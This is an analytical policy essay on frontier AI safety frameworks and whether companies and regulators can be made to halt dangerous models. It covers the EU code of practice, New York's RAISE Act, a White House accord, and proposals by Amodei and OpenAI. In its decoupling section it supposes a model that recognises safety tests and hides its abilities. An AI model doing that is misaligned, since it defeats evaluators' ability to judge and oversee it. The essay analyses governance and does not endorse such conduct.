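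The signatory itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must set its criteria in advance, usually as measurable levels of capability, and include at least one level that the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin and explain why meeting the criteria makes the risks acceptable. This resembles OpenAI's arrangement, in which leaders who want to proceed can accept the remaining risk. The important difference is that the signatory must give its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, so a regulator can read and question its reasoning.

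By August 2025 the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 4.2. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, the European law the code supports. No Chinese developer was on the first list. Seven of the twelve companies with published frameworks had therefore accepted Measure 4.2, including Cohere, whose own framework has no condition for halting. But the safety chapter applies only to companies with a model that poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk.

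The code is voluntary, but the Act requires every company that offers such a model in the European Union, including Meta, to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. Signing the code is one way to show compliance, and a company that has not signed must show it by other means. Breaking Measure 4.2 is therefore not an offence in itself, although it would be good evidence that a company had failed in its duty under the Act. A signatory that followed the code could still have to answer to the Commission, because signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

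Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation reveals. It can also order a company to restrict sales of a model, or to withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of 20 billion dollars could be fined up to 600 million dollars.

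This is the closest that any power now in force comes to letting a public authority stop a frontier model, and it does not depend on what the company promised. But the strongest orders it allows concern the European market. The Act does not expressly let the Commission halt training, and a company that withdrew a model from Europe could still sell it elsewhere and use it to build the next one.

### What happened to New York's ban

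New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) lists this ban alongside a duty to adopt a safety protocol and safeguards. The ban did not cover training. It was close to the Seoul commitment "not to deploy", but it did not depend on a company's promise or on a threshold the company set for itself.

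| Question | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, and of some smaller models derived from them | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| To what act? | To publish and follow a safety protocol, and not to deploy a model that fails the test in the next row | To publish and comply with a framework |
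| On what trigger? | For the ban, an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | None beyond the size of the model and the company |
| Who decides? | The developer at first, then the attorney general and the courts | The company chooses its promises, and the attorney general can seek penalties |
| With what exceptions? | None for the ban | The company may revise its framework |
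| How could an outsider check? | Published protocol, and incident reports within 72 hours | Published framework, and incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

Commentators disagreed about who would have judged the risk. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* read the ban as covering only models that the developer itself determined to be too dangerous, which would have made it easy to avoid. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have had extraordinary discretion to decide what was unreasonable. Both were partly right, because the developer would have had to judge the risk before release and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment afterwards.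 As Willkie gives the wording, the ban depended on the risk itself rather than the developer's opinion of it, so a court would probably have made the final decision.

Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators added back a handful of measures that went beyond California's. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing one unnamed person familiar with the talks, reported that the rewrite removed the ban, a requirement for detailed safety standards, and the duty to report security incidents. The final law restored the reporting duty but not the ban. According to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview New York*, it requires developers to report incidents to the Department of Financial Services and to publish and comply with a framework.

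New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to change it, and signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). For the fourteen weeks between the two signings, New York had a signed law against releasing unreasonably dangerous models, though nobody seems to have used it.

Lobbying is one explanation for why New York dropped the ban. Route Fifty reports that California had already changed SB 53 significantly at the request of wealthy AI developers, and New York then based its law on the result. But the Reason Foundation's objection also points to a real weakness in the ban. "Unreasonable risk", like "meaningful uplift", is so imprecise that a company could test carefully and still not know whether it was allowed to release its model. A legislature could have fixed this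 by defining the risk more exactly or by naming an agency to rule in advance. New York instead kept the duty to publish, which was easier to define and much less burdensome to follow.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to hire independent auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general, and California's own expert group had recommended third-party audits. Neither state's final law includes such audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, which predicted that campaigners would try again. In Illinois, SB 315 addresses audits. An audit would help with the last of the six questions, since someone other than the company would see the evidence. It would not by itself create a duty to stop, because an auditor who checks a company against its framework can only report breaches of that framework.

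### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and one page long. Each company commits to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not break into technical systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

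These arrangements are useful because most frameworks in 2025 did not mention internal audit. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The auditor's task is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could approve weak controls that worked as designed.

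The accord has no provision for holding a model back. Problems must be "remediated", but a company may keep training or selling the model while it works on them. The Seoul commitments, which all six companies had also signed, did include a promise to stop. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord during his company's 11-day pause in September, which the accord would not have required.

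Membership is also narrower than in Seoul. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as the companies pressing ahead and policing themselves. The signatories agreed that it may later make sense to turn the four steps into law. If Congress did so using the present wording, American companies would be legally required to check their controls but not to stop.

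### Amodei's plan for a regulator that can say no

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it made little sense for one careful company to stop while others continued. In September its chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow how quickly their models become more capable so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He proposed that companies give evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and the industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

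The September essay did not specify what a government would do, but in the sequel of 30 November Amodei outlined a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account of its five parts. Frontier companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, not only at release. They would also have to undergo outside tests covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, under a system modelled on bank supervision.

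The other two parts concern speed. A company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Finally, regulators could block the training or deployment of any model that passed a capability threshold without matching progress in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay gives no figures for them.

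Amodei's plan would have a regulator judge whether a model is safe enough to release, whereas every framework discussed so far leaves that judgment to the people who want to release it. The regulator could stop even a company that had made no commitments. All frontier companies would face the same rule, so no American developer could use a domestic rival's carelessness as an excuse. That would move the duty to stop from individual companies to the whole industry, at least within one country.

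Much would still depend on details the plan leaves to the agency. Without figures, "unacceptable risk" is no more precise than the phrase New York removed, although an agency that decided case by case before release could give a company a clear answer. The exception for safety work during the waiting period is another weakness. If a model finds a better way to train its successor to follow instructions, the successor becomes both safer and more useful, and the company would have an incentive to classify the work as safety research. The embedded evaluators might catch the worst abuses.

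According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. The difference gives a rough idea of how far the company will go before others have to follow. Diario TI adds that he presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. This fits his argument that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that breaks its word could endanger the public.

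He has also become more willing to let states go further than federal law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 framework for federal law, would have left states free to regulate matters outside the federal law's safety functions, such as child safety. The November plan would make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that obeyed the new rules would remain liable for harm they caused.

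### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The burden of proof would fall on developers, who would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each shared threshold. New York's ban would have required the state to show that a model was too dangerous.

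OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds by combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and better models score lower. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that developers already track during training, so it could serve as a trigger before anyone had built a test for each danger.

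Perplexity is harder to compare between companies. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in sixteen. One model treats the word as a single piece, so its perplexity is 16. The other splits the word into two pieces and gives each a probability of one in four, so its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word no better. Researchers can correct for this, but they also need to agree on which text to use. According to Infocom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are difficult to compare across laboratories and that the measure does not capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but they come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot verify.

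The larger gap is in who decides, since OpenAI's text leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company called on other leading developers to join its commitment never to build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control. If they all joined, the industry would have a common promise to stop, much as it had after Seoul, and each company might again interpret it for itself.

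### Whether a common rule could work

A rule for American companies solves the problem of careless competitors only inside the United States. If Chinese developers kept going, governments could use the marginal-risk argument too, each claiming that its own restraint would change little. InfoCom reports that Trump has already argued for lighter rules because of the danger that China will catch up. Amodei proposes blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres, which would preserve an American lead and give companies room to be careful. His rules on pace therefore depend on a trade policy that safety regulators do not control.

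AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also starts with domestic rules, but recommends moving to an international arrangement as early as possible. It considers a system based on how much risk each company creates, which would give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient, and let them advance when they had a strong case for safety. The project thinks this would be ideal if a government ran it well, but that risk assessments are subjective enough for a malicious or incompetent government to misuse. Its other proposals include rules on how companies allocate their computing power, which officials could measure more easily. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, which are closer to the danger but harder to check than limits on computing power.

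Some critics reject pacing altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. This disagreement affects how a law should be designed. A waiting period and a regulator may be enough if safety research can catch up within months. But if nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, waiting 90 days only postpones the danger, and a duty to stop would have to be indefinite.

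None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside his company. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that federal legislation has largely stalled but that its prospects may improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. They would still face a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.

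## Did the norm spread because it was vague?

Scholars of norms disagree about whether vagueness helps a norm spread. Finnemore and Sikkink report the view that clear and specific norms are more likely to be effective. They add that most new norms must become part of particular rules or organisations before many actors adopt them. Such rules define what counts as a violation and let early supporters coordinate their disapproval. If so, a vague norm should spread slowly, because nobody can press latecomers to do something undefined.

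Research on ambiguity suggests instead that vague wording can help an agreement gain support. Linsenmaier, Schmidt and Spandler (2021), in *On the meaning(s) of norms*, describe scholars who think precise wording can put governments off an agreement because they fear being stuck with an inflexible rule. A looser text lets parties with different aims sign the same document, which these scholars call constructive ambiguity. One example is the European Union's defence policy. There is also some evidence from human rights treaties. Governments can use reservations to join a treaty without accepting all of it, and they are more likely to attach them to provisions that create precise obligations. These governments apparently wanted to join without taking on the exact duty.

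If both views are right, one would expect many AI companies to adopt a vague norm and few to behave differently because of it.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists call this kind of gap decoupling. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, traces the idea to a 1977 paper by Meyer and Rowan. They argued that organisations often adopt rules because outsiders expect them to, even when the rules do not suit their own needs. The organisation can then keep the policy on paper and work as before.

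Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, where an organisation does what its policy requires but does not get the intended result. They think the second gap is now more common. xAI's release of Grok 4 without the promised test results was a gap between policy and practice. If a company ran every test in its framework, but the model recognised the tests and hid its abilities, the gap would be between means and ends, because the company would have kept its promises without making the public safer.

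When the link between means and ends is hard to see, Bromley and Powell expect organisations to develop more complicated structures, reform themselves constantly, and often divert resources from their main goals. Anthropic's framework shows some of these signs. It went from version 2.2 to 3.4 in about fourteen months, and the company complained that testing every three months had kept its teams from improving the tests. But a company learning from experience would also revise its rules often, so these signs do not show that its safeguards failed.

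Vague wording makes it harder to tell when a company's practice departs from its policy, since almost anything the company does will fit a promise to test "as appropriate". Having few proven breaches is therefore weak evidence of good conduct when the promises are vague.

We also cannot tell why a gap between policy and practice arose just from seeing that it exists. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under the same pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. Two AI companies might likewise both write "may consider", one because its lawyers wanted a way out of the commitment and the other because its researchers did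 not yet know what to promise.

### Publishing, testing and stopping on one grid

Because specificity and demandingness are separate properties, the three duties belong on a grid.

| | Cheap to follow | Costly to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Publish a framework by the Paris summit | Test on a fixed schedule with a fixed share of computing power; halt until safeguards pass a stated test |
| Vague | Test "as appropriate" | Stop if safeguards are inadequate |

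Testing appears twice because its burden depends on how the duty is worded. Many companies have adopted the duties in three of the four cells, at least in writing. Few have accepted duties that are both specific and burdensome. Anthropic did so in its 2023 testing rules but later removed them.

How burdensome a commitment is explains the order of adoption better than how vague it is. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework by December 2025, and eight had written conditions for halting development. The halting clauses are much vaguer than the duty to publish, so if vagueness were the main attraction, one would expect at least as many signatories to have adopted them.

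But vagueness may explain why a duty as costly as stopping gained eight adopters. A company can estimate the expected cost of accepting a halting clause by multiplying the chance that it will build a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the chance that it would then have to admit that the clause applied, and the cost of stopping. Suppose the first chance is one half and stopping would cost a billion dollars. If the clause is so clear that the company would have to stop nine times out of ten, the expected cost is 450 million dollars. If the clause is so vague that the company could find a way out nine times out of ten, the expected cost is 50 million. These figures are invented, but they show how vague wording can lower the expected cost of signing. The power to revise the framework later lowers it further.

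### Five explanations

Vagueness and ease of adoption are two of at least five possible explanations for how the frameworks spread and what they came to contain. Each explanation, if true, would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | Loose duties gain more adopters than exact ones, and companies loosen exact wording when it starts to constrain them |
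| Low cost | Companies adopt the cheapest duties most widely and promise most where they expect to pay least |
| Dependence on rivals | Duties to stop have exceptions for what rivals do, mainly at companies in a close race |
| Pressure from governments and summits | Frameworks appear around official deadlines, and adoption varies by country |
| Honest technical uncertainty | Clauses are exact where methods are mature and loose where they are not, and become more exact as the science improves |

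The best evidence that vagueness played a role comes from revisions to the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared xAI's draft framework from February 2025 with the final text from August. The draft mostly described what the company "would" do, while the final text describes what it "may" do. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. This does not prove why xAI removed them, but a company that wanted to avoid a binding threshold would have done the same. The episode suggests that vagueness helps companies keep a framework once it becomes inconvenient, but it is weaker evidence about why they adopt one.

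The evidence is mixed on whether the norm spread because it required little of companies. For 16 of the 65 criteria in the same study, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. G42, for example, promised annual outside audits of its compliance, and Naver promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. The researchers suggest that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which would make ambitious promises easier for them to make. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more to lose from strict rules, had the highest overall scores. Low demands also don't seem to be enough without a reason to adopt the norm, since eight signatories did not publish a framework that METR would count.

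Companies' record on earlier voluntary promises also fits the cost explanation, though it fits others too. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies did best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, and worst on securing model weights. Securing weights well probably costs more than watermarking. It is also less visible, so the low scores may partly reflect what companies keep secret.

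Dependence on rivals explains the exceptions well. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety, so when one company weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. The leading developers describe the problem similarly. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind warns that its framework can reduce risk effectively for society only if other organisations provide similar protection.

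The exceptions spread through the leading companies in about a year. Anthropic added one in October 2024 and OpenAI in April 2025. In September 2025 Google DeepMind began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks in its deployment decisions, which the previous version of its framework had not mentioned. G42 and Amazon, which are not among the five leading developers, have no such exception in their halting clauses.

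A rival's conduct can be a real constraint on a company as well as an excuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceeded with weaker safeguards. Either way, this explanation concerns the terms of the duty to stop, not why a company worried about its rivals would publish a framework at all, unless it hoped that they would copy it.

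The summit deadline is a better explanation for publication, since a burst of frameworks appeared around the Paris meeting, followed by a long gap. Pressure from Washington cannot have been the reason, because President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025 and American companies still published in the following weeks. They had signed a promise with a deadline and may have found it embarrassing to miss it. But the deadline explains when companies published much better than it explains which ones did, since Mistral, a French company, published nothing for the Paris summit.

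The last explanation is that companies wrote vague frameworks because they did not know enough to be precise. Protecting model weights draws on decades of work in computer security, whereas nobody has long experience of stopping users from misusing a powerful AI model. The frameworks reflect this difference. In the SaferAI study, the best company scored 74 percent for its measures to protect weights, but no company scored above 40 percent for its safeguards against misuse.

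Companies cannot blame scientific uncertainty for being vague about who makes decisions. Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could review its decisions until the September 2025 version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", though the company surely knew which committees it had. The researchers suggest that companies may be able to improve governance just by copying what already exists, while better risk analysis may require methods that nobody has invented.

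Vagueness was not the main reason the norm spread. The duty to publish was fairly exact and easy to fulfil, and it spread because companies had promised to meet a deadline. Vagueness mattered more for the duty to stop, which most companies would probably have refused to accept in writing if it had been exact. Technical uncertainty made some of this vagueness reasonable, and competition gave the leading companies a motive to keep it.

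### The landmine ban

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines suggests that a norm can be precise and still spread quickly. Its members may never use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines, and the treaty allows no reservations. They have to destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear them.

Finnemore and Sikkink report that 60 states, about a third of all states, supported a landmine ban by May 1997. They count 124 in December, when governments signed the treaty (ratification came later). Britain and France, which both produced mines, had decided to support the ban in mid-1997, and this may have encouraged others.

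The ban demanded more of some states than of others. Many of the states that signed did not make mines or expect to need them, so they gave up little. The United States refused to join, partly because it wanted to keep mines in Korea. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The ban shows that an exact norm can spread fast, but the states with the most to lose were the most likely to refuse it, or to leave when a rival became more threatening.

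A similar pattern among AI companies would be worse for the norm. A landmine ban still protects people in the countries that join, even without the United States or Russia. But a halting rule would have almost no effect on the main danger if it covered a dozen smaller developers and left out the three or four with the most capable models.

The comparison with companies also fails in other ways. Anyone can recognise a mine, but experts disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Mines had killed and maimed civilians for decades, and campaigners could show photographs of the victims. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the argument that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well when the chain from cause to effect is short. Most of the harms that frameworks are meant to prevent are in the future, and the chain of causes leading to them is long. Most armies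 could also do without mines, while a frontier model may be a company's main product.

It is also harder for a state to leave the treaty. It has to give six months' notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. No AI framework prevents a company from dropping its commitments during the kind of crisis they were meant for.

### The responsibility to protect

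The responsibility to protect is closer to what companies have adopted. In 2001 an international commission proposed that if a government could not or would not protect its people from mass killing, other states should do so. It listed criteria for when military force would be justified. At the 2005 United Nations summit, member states unanimously endorsed the principle but left out the criteria.

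The governments declared only that they were "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case, if national authorities were "manifestly failing" to protect their people. They did not specify what the action should be or how bad a failure had to be to justify it. In March 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. In October, Russia and China vetoed a far milder resolution on Syria. Because the text left each case to the Council, a government could support the first decision, oppose the second and still claim to accept the principle.

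Most halting clauses have the same structure. The trigger is a situation that everyone would agree is unacceptable, and the party with the power to act decides whether it has arisen. The history also resembles that of the frameworks in one respect, since the version that won universal support was less exact than the one its advocates first proposed.

But members of the Security Council vote in public on killings that journalists and refugees can describe, while a company judges its own product, often using evidence that only its staff can see. Council members are also usually deciding whether to act against someone else's wrongdoing, while a company decides whether to give up revenue. Both differences make a vague clause weaker in a framework than in the summit text. However, a company can halt its work without anyone else's agreement, whereas a single veto can block the Council.

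### What twenty companies can show

Twenty signatories are too few to distinguish between five overlapping explanations. The clearest contrast is that nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework by December 2025, compared with three of the nine others. If publication were unrelated to nationality, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in fifteen. The companies also influenced one another and chose whether to sign, so they are not twenty independent cases.

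Testing whether vagueness attracted signatures at the Seoul summit would require offering the same companies an exact text and seeing who refused, and no such comparison exists. Perhaps only five of the sixteen would have signed an exact text, or perhaps all of them would have, because none wanted to be absent from the announcement.

The number of frameworks that appear to contain a clause depends on who assesses them. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks specified when or how often the company would test its models. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the same twelve 10 percent or less for the frequency of their tests. At least four frameworks therefore met METR's criterion but got almost no credit from SaferAI. Both assessments may be right, since METR looked for a commitment and SaferAI for a regular schedule. A researcher could report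 that duties to test had spread widely or that they had not, depending on which assessment she used.

### Can a vague norm become exact later?

Defenders of a vague norm can argue that agreement has to come before detail. Once companies have accepted a duty in general terms, critics can quote it, and later disputes can fill in its meaning. Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* (2022) gives an example from international criminal justice. The norm that people who commit atrocities should not go unpunished was once compatible with amnesties and pardons, as in South Africa's transition from apartheid. Most interpretations now rule them out, although governments and courts have argued about the norm throughout. According to the essay, the norm's openness helped it survive these arguments.

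Linsenmaier and colleagues identify four ways actors deal with a norm's unclear meaning: they discuss it, ask a third party to rule on it, try to settle it themselves, alone or together, or act on their own reading in a particular case. So far AI companies have mostly done the last. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 which work on Astra could continue, it was in effect deciding what its halting clause meant. Such decisions do not bind other companies and may not bind the same company in a later case.

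The ozone agreements suggest what else has to happen for a vague agreement to become precise. Governments signed the vague Vienna Convention in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol added numerical limits only two years later. Officials could count production of the harmful chemicals in tonnes. Manufacturers were already looking for substitutes, which lowered the expected cost. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, so members had less reason to fear losing their markets to outsiders.

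Frontier AI does not yet meet these conditions. No test measures biological danger the way tonnes measure chemical production, so experts could agree on a limit and still dispute whether a model had exceeded it. A company that stops also has little protection from companies that continue, although a national law or a rule for access to a large market could provide some.

Someone other than the company also has to be able to settle what a clause means. The European Commission has some of this authority under the AI Act, and a Californian court would gain some if the attorney general sued over a framework. How they use it will matter too. *International Norm Disputes* finds that in its recent cases, which include the responsibility to protect, objections shifted from how a norm applied to whether it was valid when states thought international institutions were treating them unfairly. If Anthropic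 or OpenAI wrote the exact version of a halting rule, a competitor could reasonably suspect that the rule favoured its author.

Wijen argues that the writers of a standard face a trade-off when outsiders cannot easily see what firms do or what results follow. Uniform, concrete rules with strong incentives make firms comply, but they suit complicated and varied problems badly, so firms may comply without achieving the goal. Loose rules leave room for both judgment and evasion. He suggests designing the main rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging firms to adopt the goal as their own, and allowing special rules for special circumstances. For AI, this could mean fixing who decides, by what date and with what outside review, while letting the tests change as the science improves.

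None of this will happen just because time passes. The two companies that revised their frameworks during the SaferAI study, xAI and Google DeepMind, both made important passages less exact. Google DeepMind, for instance, first gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold for automated research, but later referred only to "historical rates". The best time to agree on an exact threshold is before any company has a model close to it, while no company knows which of them will have to stop first.
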